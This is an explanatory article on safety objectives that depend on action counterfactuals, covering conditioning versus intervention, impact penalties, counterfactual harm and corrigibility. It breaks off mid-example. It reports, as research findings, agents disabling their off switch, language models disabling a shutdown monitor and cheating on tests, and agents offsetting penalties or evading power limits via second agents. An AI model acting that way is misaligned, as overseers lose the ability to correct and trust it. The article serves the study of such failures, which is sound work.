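# Safety objectives that depend on what an agent would have caused by choosing differently

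## Counterfactuals about one's own choice

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if some fact were different, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge, free action and harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts, and they still disagree about what makes one true. Some safety objectives for AI systems also depend on counterfactuals. These objectives require a system to compare the act it is considering with another, such as doing nothing, and to hold back if the comparison is unfavourable. The system therefore needs a number for an act it may never take. This number is easy to calculate when the system's model does not include the system itself, but hard even to define when the model includes the system and can predict its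 choice.

### A robot that may deliver or wait

For example, a delivery robot is standing in an open yard with a parcel. It can deliver now or wait an hour, and it delivers whenever its safety rule allows. The rule allows delivery only if the expected damage from delivering exceeds the expected damage from waiting by no more than 2 units. Delivering means crossing the customer's lawn, which does 5 units of damage in any weather. Waiting does no damage on a calm day, but a storm would flood the yard and ruin the parcel, doing 10 units of damage. Storms come on one day in five.

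The robot is an agent, a system that selects acts according to their likely effects. Its policy is the rule that determines its next act from what it has observed. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from the history of acts and observations to the next act. The robot's world model is its internal description of the state of the world and what leads to what, with probabilities where it is unsure.

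The robot scores an act by multiplying the damage in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the act, then adding up the products. This is a version of expected utility with damage in place of value, so lower is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why the probabilities must take the act into account. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes the probability of passing.

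The rule compares what the robot does with a fixed default act, waiting, and the damage predicted for waiting is the baseline. Impact penalties, which penalize a system for side effects, also need a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that the appropriate default depends on the question. It is a placebo if one asks what harm a medicine does, and the standard clinical policy if one asks about a negligent decision. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the same comparison, measuring harm as the expected gain in utility had the AI taken the default decision instead. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents in which the contract specifies the default in advance, because an operator who saw the charge first could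 choose the default that made it smallest.

The robot therefore needs a statement of the form "if I waited, the expected damage would be N units". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a statement an action counterfactual.

### Three readings of "if I had waited"

In an example from the philosophical literature, "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. We judge the first sentence by adding a piece of information to what we already believe, and the second by imagining that history had taken another course. The robot's "if I had waited" is ambiguous in the same way, and it has a further reading that matters for programs.

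**Conditioning** treats the robot's choice as evidence about the world. Suppose the robot has a low-level controller that senses falling air pressure and biases the robot towards waiting, and that the planning software cannot see the controller's readings. In the planner's model, which is based on the fleet's records, robots of this type wait on 80% of the days when a storm is coming and on 20% of calm days. If 20 days in a hundred are stormy, the robot waits on 16 of them and on 16 of the 80 calm days, so half of all waits come before a storm. If the planner learns that the robot waits, the probability of a storm should therefore rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the expected damage from waiting is 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. Delivering also does 5 units of damage, so the difference is zero and the rule allows delivery.

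**Intervention** treats the "if" as a change that somebody makes from outside. For example, a technician puts the brake on, and the robot waits regardless of what its controller has sensed. In causal modelling notation this is do(wait), which replaces the mechanism that normally determines the act with the constant "wait". The act then carries no information about air pressure, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. The expected damage from waiting is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. Delivering does 3 units more damage than that, so the rule forbids delivering.

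So the same facts and the same rule give opposite orders. Everitt and colleagues write the two calculations side by side, with s for the hidden state (here the weather), a for the act and e for what the agent then observes:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning treats the act as evidence about the hidden state, while intervention does not. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in 1978 between two kinds of expected utility, one measuring how welcome the news of an act is and the other how effective the act is. For the robot, intervention seems clearly right, because waiting does not cause storms. The choice is less clear when the hidden state is someone's prediction of the robot's act, and decision theorists have argued about such cases for more than half a century.

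Ordinary speech does not settle which reading to use, because both can sound reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend, a thrill-seeker but not suicidal, who sits on the edge of a high roof and then steps safely away. One can hold the past fixed up to the jump and say that the friend would have died, because there was no net. One can also revise the past to make sense of the jump and say that the friend would have jumped only if there had been a net, and so would have lived. Philosophers call this second reading backtracking. It revises the past much as conditioning on the wait revises the estimate of the weather.

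Suppose the planner is a program, A(). Under the **implication** reading, the counterfactual consists of what one can deduce from its code, the rest of the world model and the supposition that A() returns "wait". If the depot runs a copy of A() on the same inputs to plan its loading bay, the supposition implies that the depot's copy also returned "wait", whereas a technician braking the robot's wheels would change nothing at the depot.

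A problem arises when the program is deterministic and returns "deliver", because the supposition that it returns "wait" is then false. In classical logic, a false statement implies every statement, so "if A() returns 'wait', the damage is 0" and "if A() returns 'wait', the damage is 1,000" are both true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a simpler example. The possible outputs are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but the program's code always outputs Low. A procedure that ranks outputs by what it can prove about them may rank Med the best, because it can prove a payoff of 3 from the false premise that the program outputs Med.

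Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and the standard theories make all counterpossibles true. Many people find this hard to accept. If Hobbes had squared the circle, which is impossible, he would have been a famous mathematician, but it does not seem to follow that he would have ended world hunger. Those who want to call the second claim false usually add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and must then explain which impossible world is closest to ours. A robot's designer does not yet have a finished theory of counterpossibles to use.

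### Agents outside and inside their models

An engineer who studies the robot from outside has none of these worries. The engineer can write down a table with two rows, "deliver: 5" and "wait: 2", and read off the answer. The act is an input to the table, and nothing in the table determines which act the robot chooses.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He is not part of the game, and he can look for the presses that score best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. Her choice of act is itself a fact about that environment, and she picks only one act, so it is unclear what it means for that act to be better than the others. Everitt and colleagues call a model of Alexei's kind dualistic. For each act a, it gives a distribution P_a over what the agent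 will observe, and it suits a program that plays chess or go. For an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models, P_a is not given and has to be constructed. Two candidates are P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)).

In the yard example, an embedded robot's model includes its battery, its pressure-sensing controller and its planning program. If everything else in the model leads to "deliver", nothing in it marks "wait" as an open option. Yet the robot must consider what would happen if it waited. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that even an algorithm that always picks the best act must consider the acts it rejects, and that a world in which it picks one of those must also differ from the real world in some other way, since everything in the real world led to the act it did pick.

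A counterfactual about an agent's choice depends on which facts are kept when the choice changes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match. To say that the match would have lit if struck, one must keep the facts that it was dry and that oxygen was present, but not the fact that it stayed unlit. Goodman found no way to list the facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals. Conditioning, intervention and implication each keep different facts. Under conditioning, the weather may change to fit the act. Intervention keeps the weather the same but breaks the link from the controller to the act. Implication keeps the program the same and supposes an output that the program does not produce.

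The choice of list matters more when an agent predicts its own actions. Everitt and colleagues require an agent's model to give every available act some positive probability, since the agent could not otherwise condition on that act. They also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, and they accept that the model will differ from reality in this respect. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that unconditional probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation, though he does not say that having them is incoherent. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies to the main arguments for banning these probabilities and suggests several uses for them. Adopting Levi's view would not solve the robot's problem. Without a probability of waiting, the planner would lose the usual definition of a probability conditional on waiting, but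 it would still need a baseline.

The objection that real systems do not know themselves well enough for any of this to matter has some force for current language models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pushback, and compared the answers with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. The models' forecasts correlated with their behaviour at 0.04 when they were given only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they were given the exact test items. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did no worse, at 0.28. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow forecasts but also changed the behaviour being forecast. Other work is less discouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained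 to predict their own behaviour beat other models trained to predict it, and a rival study that attributes such results to each model's being most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed.

The difficulty remains even when an agent is unsure what it will do. The robot's planner was far from certain of the robot's choice (its model gave waiting a probability of 0.32), and conditioning and intervention still disagreed by 3 units. Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried that knowing their own actions will cause problems for future machines. They study the case because it exposes a confusion that remains even when everything about the world is known and the agent need only pick the larger of two sums of money.

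### The robot's act and the operator's button

Many counterfactuals that matter for safety concern something other than the agent's own act, such as whether a robot would have stopped if the operator had pressed the red button. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) works through a question of this type, about an agent that walks through one of two gates towards a reward. An analyst with access to the simulator can find out what would have happened with the other gate open by resetting the episode, opening that gate and watching. Without that access, the analyst has to rely on what is known about similar agents and cannot check the answer. The difficulty is a lack of information, which is also a familiar problem in medicine and history.

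The robot can treat the button in the same way, by running its model of the operator with the button pressed and following the consequences to the end before it decides. It cannot treat its own act like this, because a full prediction of the act would have to include the calculation now in progress, and the result of that calculation depends on the number the prediction is supposed to supply. Questions about outside events normally don't involve this self-reference, but they do when the event depends on a forecast of the agent. If the operator reads the robot's code and presses the button only when the code is going to return "deliver", a question about the button is partly a question about the robot's choice.

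### Where the missing number comes from

Any method for computing action counterfactuals has to specify where the value for the untaken act comes from and what would correct that value if it were wrong.

After the robot delivers, somebody can inspect the lawn and check the model's figure of 5. The robot cannot also wait on the same occasion, so its prediction for waiting cannot be checked this way. Richens and colleagues make the general point that nobody can jointly measure outcomes under incompatible acts, so data alone cannot settle what would have happened in an individual case. Averages are easier to estimate. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains that a randomised trial can identify the distribution of outcomes under each option separately, though not how the two outcomes are related in one individual. That would be enough for the robot's rule, which compares two averages.

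But the trial has to match the reading. If a coin toss decides which robots wait, waiting is independent of the weather, and the average damage will be near 2, the figure for do(wait). Among robots that chose to wait, the average will be near 5. Each set of data can check only one of these figures. Neither helps with implication when the "if" part is false, because the problem is in the logic and more data can't fix it.

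All such checks need someone to wait now and then. Suppose waiting would really cause 2 units of damage, but the robot's model predicts 9. Delivery then looks 4 units better than waiting, so the rule allows it and the robot delivers every day. Each day it records 5 units of damage, as its model predicted, and it never gets evidence against the 9. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. The agent avoids an act because of a wrong belief about it, and so never gets the feedback that would correct the belief. In the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about choosing between two banknotes, the mistaken belief even helps to make itself true.

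The opposite mistake is much less likely to persist. A robot that overestimates the safety of waiting will wait, and the flooded parcels will soon appear in its records. This is a bad asymmetry for a safety rule, because the error that persists is the one that lets the robot go ahead.

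## Safety objectives that compare an act with an alternative

The robot's rule is a hard limit, which either allows a delivery or forbids it. Most published objectives of this type subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead, so that a valuable task can justify some disturbance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total for each step:

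r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the reward for the task. In the second, sₜ₊₁ is the state that the act leads to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the difference. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but when crossing a room it will walk round a vase rather than knock it over to save a second. The designer chooses s′ and d separately, and the choice of s′ determines whether the objective contains an action counterfactual.

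### A vase on a conveyor belt

A conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Its designers want it to do that and then leave the vase alone.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work. It is a record of the past, so it involves no counterfactual. The vase was whole at the start, so the penalty gives the agent a further reason to rescue it. But the baseline causes problems when the world is supposed to change. If the belt instead carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats it, and the agent receives a penalty for the difference. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

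The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks in that world, so after the rescue an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit per step and 15 steps remain. Having already collected its reward, the agent can avoid most of the 15 units by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, a behavior called offsetting.

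The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues take from Alexander Turner and his co-authors, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last act. When the agent rescues the vase, it is penalized once for the difference between a vase on the floor and a vase on the belt. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe and would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so putting it back on the belt would not reduce the agent's penalty.

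Only the last of the three baselines is an action counterfactual in the strict sense, a claim about a single untaken act. It requires forecasting more than one step ahead because some effects are delayed. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the model forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent idle in each, and compare the two futures. They call these runs inaction rollouts.

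For d they propose relative reachability. Let R(x; z) be 1 if the agent is already in state z, a smaller number the more steps it needs to get from x to z, and 0 if it cannot get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_z max{R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0}

A simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives any irreversible change the full penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized the same as breaking one.

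The 2018 experiments used gridworlds, toy environments made of squares, and agents that learned a table with a value for each act in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The results below are for relative reachability in the form just given, averaged over 20 random seeds with the best of eight values of β.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase and leaves it |
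| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it |

The inaction baseline also passed the vase test when R ignored the number of steps. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version gave the agent no penalty to offset. In another test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. The simpler measure failed this test with every baseline because it gave the same penalty for pushing the box into a corner as for pushing it somewhere it could be moved back from.

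These experiments show that interference and offsetting follow from the definition of the baseline, but not that an agent can work out the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment for calculating the result of doing nothing, and the model did not include the agent's own decision-making. The agents were outside the environment they modelled, as Alexei in the previous section is outside his game.

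The stepwise baseline is not always an improvement either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. Some offsetting would be desirable here. The paper distinguishes changes that are a means to the task, such as the open door, from changes that are the point of the task, such as the rescued vase. Neither inaction baseline separates them. One proposed remedy is to keep the ordinary inaction baseline and continue rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but this gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

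### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, also from Turner and his co-authors, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task, and the agent pays for changing its ability to achieve them. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the value, according to goal i, of taking act a in state s and then pursuing goal i as well as possible. Write ∅ for the default act of doing nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the penalty as

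Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

For example, suppose the delivery robot has two auxiliary goals, a full battery and a position near the gate. If it waits, the goals are worth 10 and 4. If it delivers, they are worth 7 and 6. The penalty for delivering is (3 + 2) / 14, or about 0.36. The default is to wait one step, after which the Q-values assume that the agent pursues each goal as well as it can.

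Delivering improves the robot's position with respect to the gate, and the robot is penalized for that too. The penalty uses the absolute value because an agent that suddenly becomes able to achieve many goals may be gathering power. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents could disable their own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled it, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. However, Naiff and Goel report an argument that an agent can evade a limit on its own power by building a second agent, since the Q-values measure only what the first one can do.

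The act not taken appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this formula. If the robot wrongly believed that waiting would leave it with 7 and 6, the penalty for delivering would be zero.

Naiff and Goel suggest that a baseline of future inaction avoids counterfactual reasoning and requires only causal reasoning, because the agent is considering an act that it could still take. This is right for an agent outside its model, but the baseline only partly avoids counterfactual reasoning for an embedded agent, because the agent's model may already imply that it won't take the act.

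In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein defined low impact by comparing the world given that somebody switches the AI on with the world given that nobody does. The operators control whether the AI is switched on. Naiff and Goel restate the idea for single acts, asking that P(g | a, b) be close to P(g | ∅, b), where g is a future event and b is background information. The algebra hardly changes, but the restatement introduces a difficulty because it conditions on the agent's own choice and so treats that choice as evidence.

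Better forecasting can make a penalty of this kind less effective. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement changes the later weather, and an agent with a very good physics model can predict this. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent receives a large penalty for everything it does. Either it stops acting, or its designers lower the weight of the penalty until it no longer deters serious side effects or trivial ones. Limiting the agent's foresight would be a poor solution, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

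### Harm relative to a default act

Impact penalties compare states of the world, whereas the definition of harm in *Counterfactual Harm* compares how a person fares. Let ā be the default act, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility. The harm done by act a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y* runs over the outcomes the person might have had under the default act, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The max keeps only the outcomes in which the person would have been better off. To judge an act in advance, the agent averages h over the outcomes it expects.

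Richens and his co-authors illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive, but 10 of the 20 killed by the second would have lived without it. The expected harm relative to no treatment is therefore 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. An agent that maximizes U − λh, where λ is its aversion to harm, prefers the first treatment for any λ above zero.

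The robot's rule cannot distinguish these treatments because it compares averages, which are equal. The definition of harm requires the outcome that the default act would have had in the individual case. *Counterfactual Harm* obtains this from a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and a random term. The method keeps the random terms consistent with what happened, replaces the equation for the act with the default, and recalculates the outcome. This is the intervention do(ā), applied to a case whose actual outcome is known.

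The calculation assumes that the equations are known and that no hidden factor influences both the act and the outcome. The second assumption fails in the robot's yard because an approaching storm affects both the robot's choice and the damage from waiting.

Richens and his co-authors prove that objectives without a counterfactual term, which depend only on the act, the circumstances and the outcome, cannot reliably avoid harm. If the user cares enough about outcomes, and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, then for each such objective there is some change in how outcomes follow from acts that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful policy. Retraining the agent after the change does not prevent this.

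They also calculated doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. At λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose with 2% less benefit had 90% less expected harm. No patient received these doses, and the harm figures depend on the model's estimate of what the same patient would have experienced without the drug.

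Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to sequences of decisions. Their harm rate is the share of people in circumstances x who do worse under act a than they would under a reference act a′:

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

The agent maximizes the outcome minus a weighted harm rate, Y(a) − β · HR(x; a, a′), summed over time with later steps discounted. In the paper's opening example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery first and medication second gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of a quarter.

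Nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient, so the harm rate depends on an assumption about how they are correlated. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, Li and colleagues obtain

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and r′ are the average outcomes of the two acts, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an act does better than the reference by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 1. With ρ = 0, the act harms 24% of people. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 16%, and with ρ = 0.9 it is about 1%. All three fit the same data equally well. Li and colleagues accept that data cannot reveal ρ, and they advise trying a range of values.

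They first tested the method in simulations, where the program generates both outcomes, so the true harm is known. Their policy caused the least harm of the four they compared and usually had the second-best outcomes, behind a policy that ignored harm. They then used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the reference. The policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. With β = 3 and ρ = 0, the harm-averse policy had an outcome of 5.32 and a harm rate of 0.12. Raising β to 7 lowered these to 5.10 and 0.07.

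The HIV result is weaker evidence than the simulations. Its harm rates are estimated with the formula above, so an error in the formula would distort both the training and the test. The policy that ignored harm also has the same reported harm rate for every ρ, although the formula would normally give different ones. Li and colleagues may have scored all the policies with one value of ρ, in which case varying ρ tested only its effect on training.

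### Accepting correction

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Most goals give an agent some reason to resist, since it will achieve less of its current goal if somebody replaces that goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one by comparing two of the agent's own acts.

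The construction first gives the agent a free choice, with every act, between accepting and refusing updates. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to do anything expensive, such as sabotaging the channel through which updates arrive. The agent then gets a new reward. For any act, it receives the value that the act would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not it does refuse, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. In symbols, with i = 0 for refusing and i = 1 for accepting,

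R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

In Hudson's example, a robot must pass a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can go straight to its target, or first detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The values below are illustrative, with δ = 1.

| Act | Original goal | Transformed goal |
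|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and accepts shutdown.

The default act is the same physical act combined with a refusal. A successfully trained agent never refuses, so the 10 in the first row is a prediction about an act it doesn't take. Suppose the robot had learned its values only from episodes in which it accepted shutdown. It might then value going straight at 5 even when combined with a refusal, because in its experience that route often ends in a shutdown. Going straight and accepting would score 6 and pressing the button and accepting would score 9, so the robot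 would block the requests. Hudson's training method guards against this by making an "accept" take effect only with a certain probability, which falls as training goes on, so the agent sees what happens when an update does not go through. When no request arrives, refusing and accepting have the same results, so the agent can learn about both from either.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The agent also loses no performance before the first update request, as long as the same act has the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. This condition fails if people or machines read the agent's goal and react to it. Another theorem covers the creation of new agents, assuming the designers can list the acts that would create incorrigible ones. A gap remains where the agent can block updates without any disadvantage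 to itself, and Hudson advises building the update channel so that any interference has some disadvantage for the agent.

In a gridworld version of the shutdown example, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour, and the alternatives, including rewards for accepting updates, almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when they learned that they could, and in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat about nine times in ten, which is consistent with the method's aim of making a bad goal correctable without improving it. Because the prompt described the transformed goal in words, the experiment did not test whether a system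 can estimate the value of refusing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead uses five separate scores, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a safety score.

Nayebi's impact score compares the agent's expectations for a set of auxiliary goals before an act with its expectations afterwards. It resembles attainable utility preservation but does not compare the act with an alternative. The formulas contain a "no-op", but this is defined as leaving the world exactly as it is and is not an act the agent can choose, so the baseline is the agent's current belief. Like the starting-state baseline, this avoids predicting the effects of an untaken act, but it would have a similar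 drawback in a world that changes by itself. A robot in the yard would be penalized for the effects of a storm that arrived while it was acting.

The version with many steps does compare an act with an alternative. The agent must not choose an act that raises the expected loss of human control above the level expected under a no-op. Loss of control is a number between 0 and 1, and each act adds a drift assigned by the designer, plus some noise. Suppose control loss is 0.20, delivering has a drift of 0.05, and the no-op has none. The comparison is then 0.25 against 0.20, so the agent must not deliver. The value for the untaken act comes from the designer's table, which may be wrong, and not from a forecast by the agent. Read literally, the condition rules out every act with more drift than the no-op.

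Nayebi proves that with exact scores and suitable weights, an agent in a one-round game always waits for human approval, tells the truth and leaves the off switch working. If the scores and the planning are slightly off, the probability of a failure grows in proportion to the error. But the error bound has to hold for every possible history, including those that the agent's own choices keep from occurring, and a learned score is least likely to be accurate for those histories. The paper reports no experiments.

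### Who chooses the default act

Hudson's construction determines the default, but in most other schemes a person has to choose it, and the verdict can depend entirely on that choice.

Richens and his co-authors give the example of Alice, who does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has done him no harm. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, and the harm is their full value to him. In a medical example, a patient with the disease described earlier goes untreated and dies. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is no treatment, so the harm is zero. For a doctor whose guidelines require the first treatment, the default is that treatment, which would have saved the patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6 of a life. The act, the outcome and the causal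 model are the same for the passer-by and the doctor. *Counterfactual Harm* leaves the choice of default to whoever applies the measure, because it depends on what the agent owed the person, which a causal model doesn't contain.

Li and colleagues likewise fix the reference act in advance, for example as the less aggressive of two treatments, and they also allow a whole policy to serve as the reference. Engineers more often use inaction as the reference. Inaction is a reasonable default for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous for a system that has to keep steering. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where a moment of inaction leads to a crash. The penalty then compares every act with that crash. The agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that going back to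 the starting state doesn't necessarily help, as the agent may have taken over a car that was already moving. An expert could write a safe default policy for the car, such as following the road, but that takes work for each new task and is not always feasible.

An objective can also compare the agent's performance with a world that never had the agent in it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys an agent, and counts any performance below it as detrimental. For the car, this might mean that a human keeps driving. The model has a separate set of probabilities for the world without the agent, and the designer chooses between the two worlds. Because the agent's own choice plays no part, this baseline is useful to an analyst but gives less guidance to an agent that is already driving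 and has to decide whether to turn. For a system that answers questions, the default may be to withhold the answer, in which case the comparison has to include any effect of the answer itself.

### When the robot is wrong about waiting

The penalty fails on the winding road because the default is bad, even though all the predictions are correct. A safeguard can also fail with a good default if the agent is wrong about what the default would lead to.

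Suppose the robot's customer has just reseeded the lawn, so that crossing it now does 9 units of damage. Waiting still does 2 on average, so delivering does 7 units more and the rule forbids it. If the robot wrongly believes that waiting would do 10 units of damage, it calculates that delivering would do 1 unit less, and the rule allows it. The robot then crosses the lawn and does 9 units of damage, as it predicted, so the outcome doesn't correct its false belief about waiting.

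The robot's false belief about the act it does not take is enough to disable the safeguard, even though the limit of 2 units, the choice of default and the forecast for delivering are all correct. A smaller error would also be enough, because the rule allows delivery whenever the robot estimates the damage from waiting at 7 units or more.

A penalty in place of the limit would fail in a similar way. A penalty for extra damage would fall from 7 units to 0, and a penalty for any difference, in the style of attainable utility preservation, would fall from 7 units to 1. If the robot's training rewards completed deliveries and also shapes its damage forecasts, it may reinforce the error, because a robot that overestimates the damage from waiting completes more deliveries.

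The robot could plausibly arrive at the figure of 10, which is the damage a storm does, by treating its own decision to wait as proof that a storm was coming.

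## Conditioning on an act the agent expects not to take

Suppose the delivery robot's planner always chooses to deliver, and the robot waits only when its pressure-sensing controller overrides the planner, which happens only before storms. Every wait in the fleet's records then comes before a storm. A planner that conditions on waiting will assign a storm probability 1 and estimate the damage from waiting at 10 units. If a technician held the robot back on a random day, the expected damage would be 2 units.

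The planner's mistake comes from the central rule of evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. The rule selects the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the value of outcome o. V(a) is the weighted sum from the first section, with each probability conditioned on the act. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision* point out that even causal decision theorists tend to accept V(a) as a measure of how desirable the proposition "I take act a" is. But they deny that an agent should use it to choose an act.

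The rule appeals to engineers because it needs no causal model, only a record of which outcomes went with which acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adopts it partly for this reason, since the predictive models in current machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

### Zero divided by zero

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

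P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take a, then P(a) = 0. P(o and a) cannot be larger than P(a), so it is also 0, and the ratio is 0/0. This is undefined, because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0. A robot that is certain to deliver could therefore estimate the damage from waiting as 2, 10 or 1,000 units without contradicting any of its other probabilities.

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and input, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code and input is already certain what it will do. Real programs cannot work out everything that follows from their code, but they may still become nearly certain of what they will do.

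Karl Popper and others treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so P(o | a) can have a value even when P(a) is 0. But their axioms permit many different values, so someone still has to choose one. A more common remedy is to keep the agent slightly unsure which act it will take, as Everitt and colleagues do by requiring every act to have positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein call this remedy partial and unsatisfactory.

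### A right turn that only a fault produces

This example comes from Demski and Garrabrant, though the numbers here are illustrative. A self-driving car always turns left at a certain junction. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Damaged cars crash 90% of the time, but both roads are safe for an undamaged car. The left road carries a penalty of 10 units for time and fuel, the right road carries a penalty of 5, and a crash adds 100.

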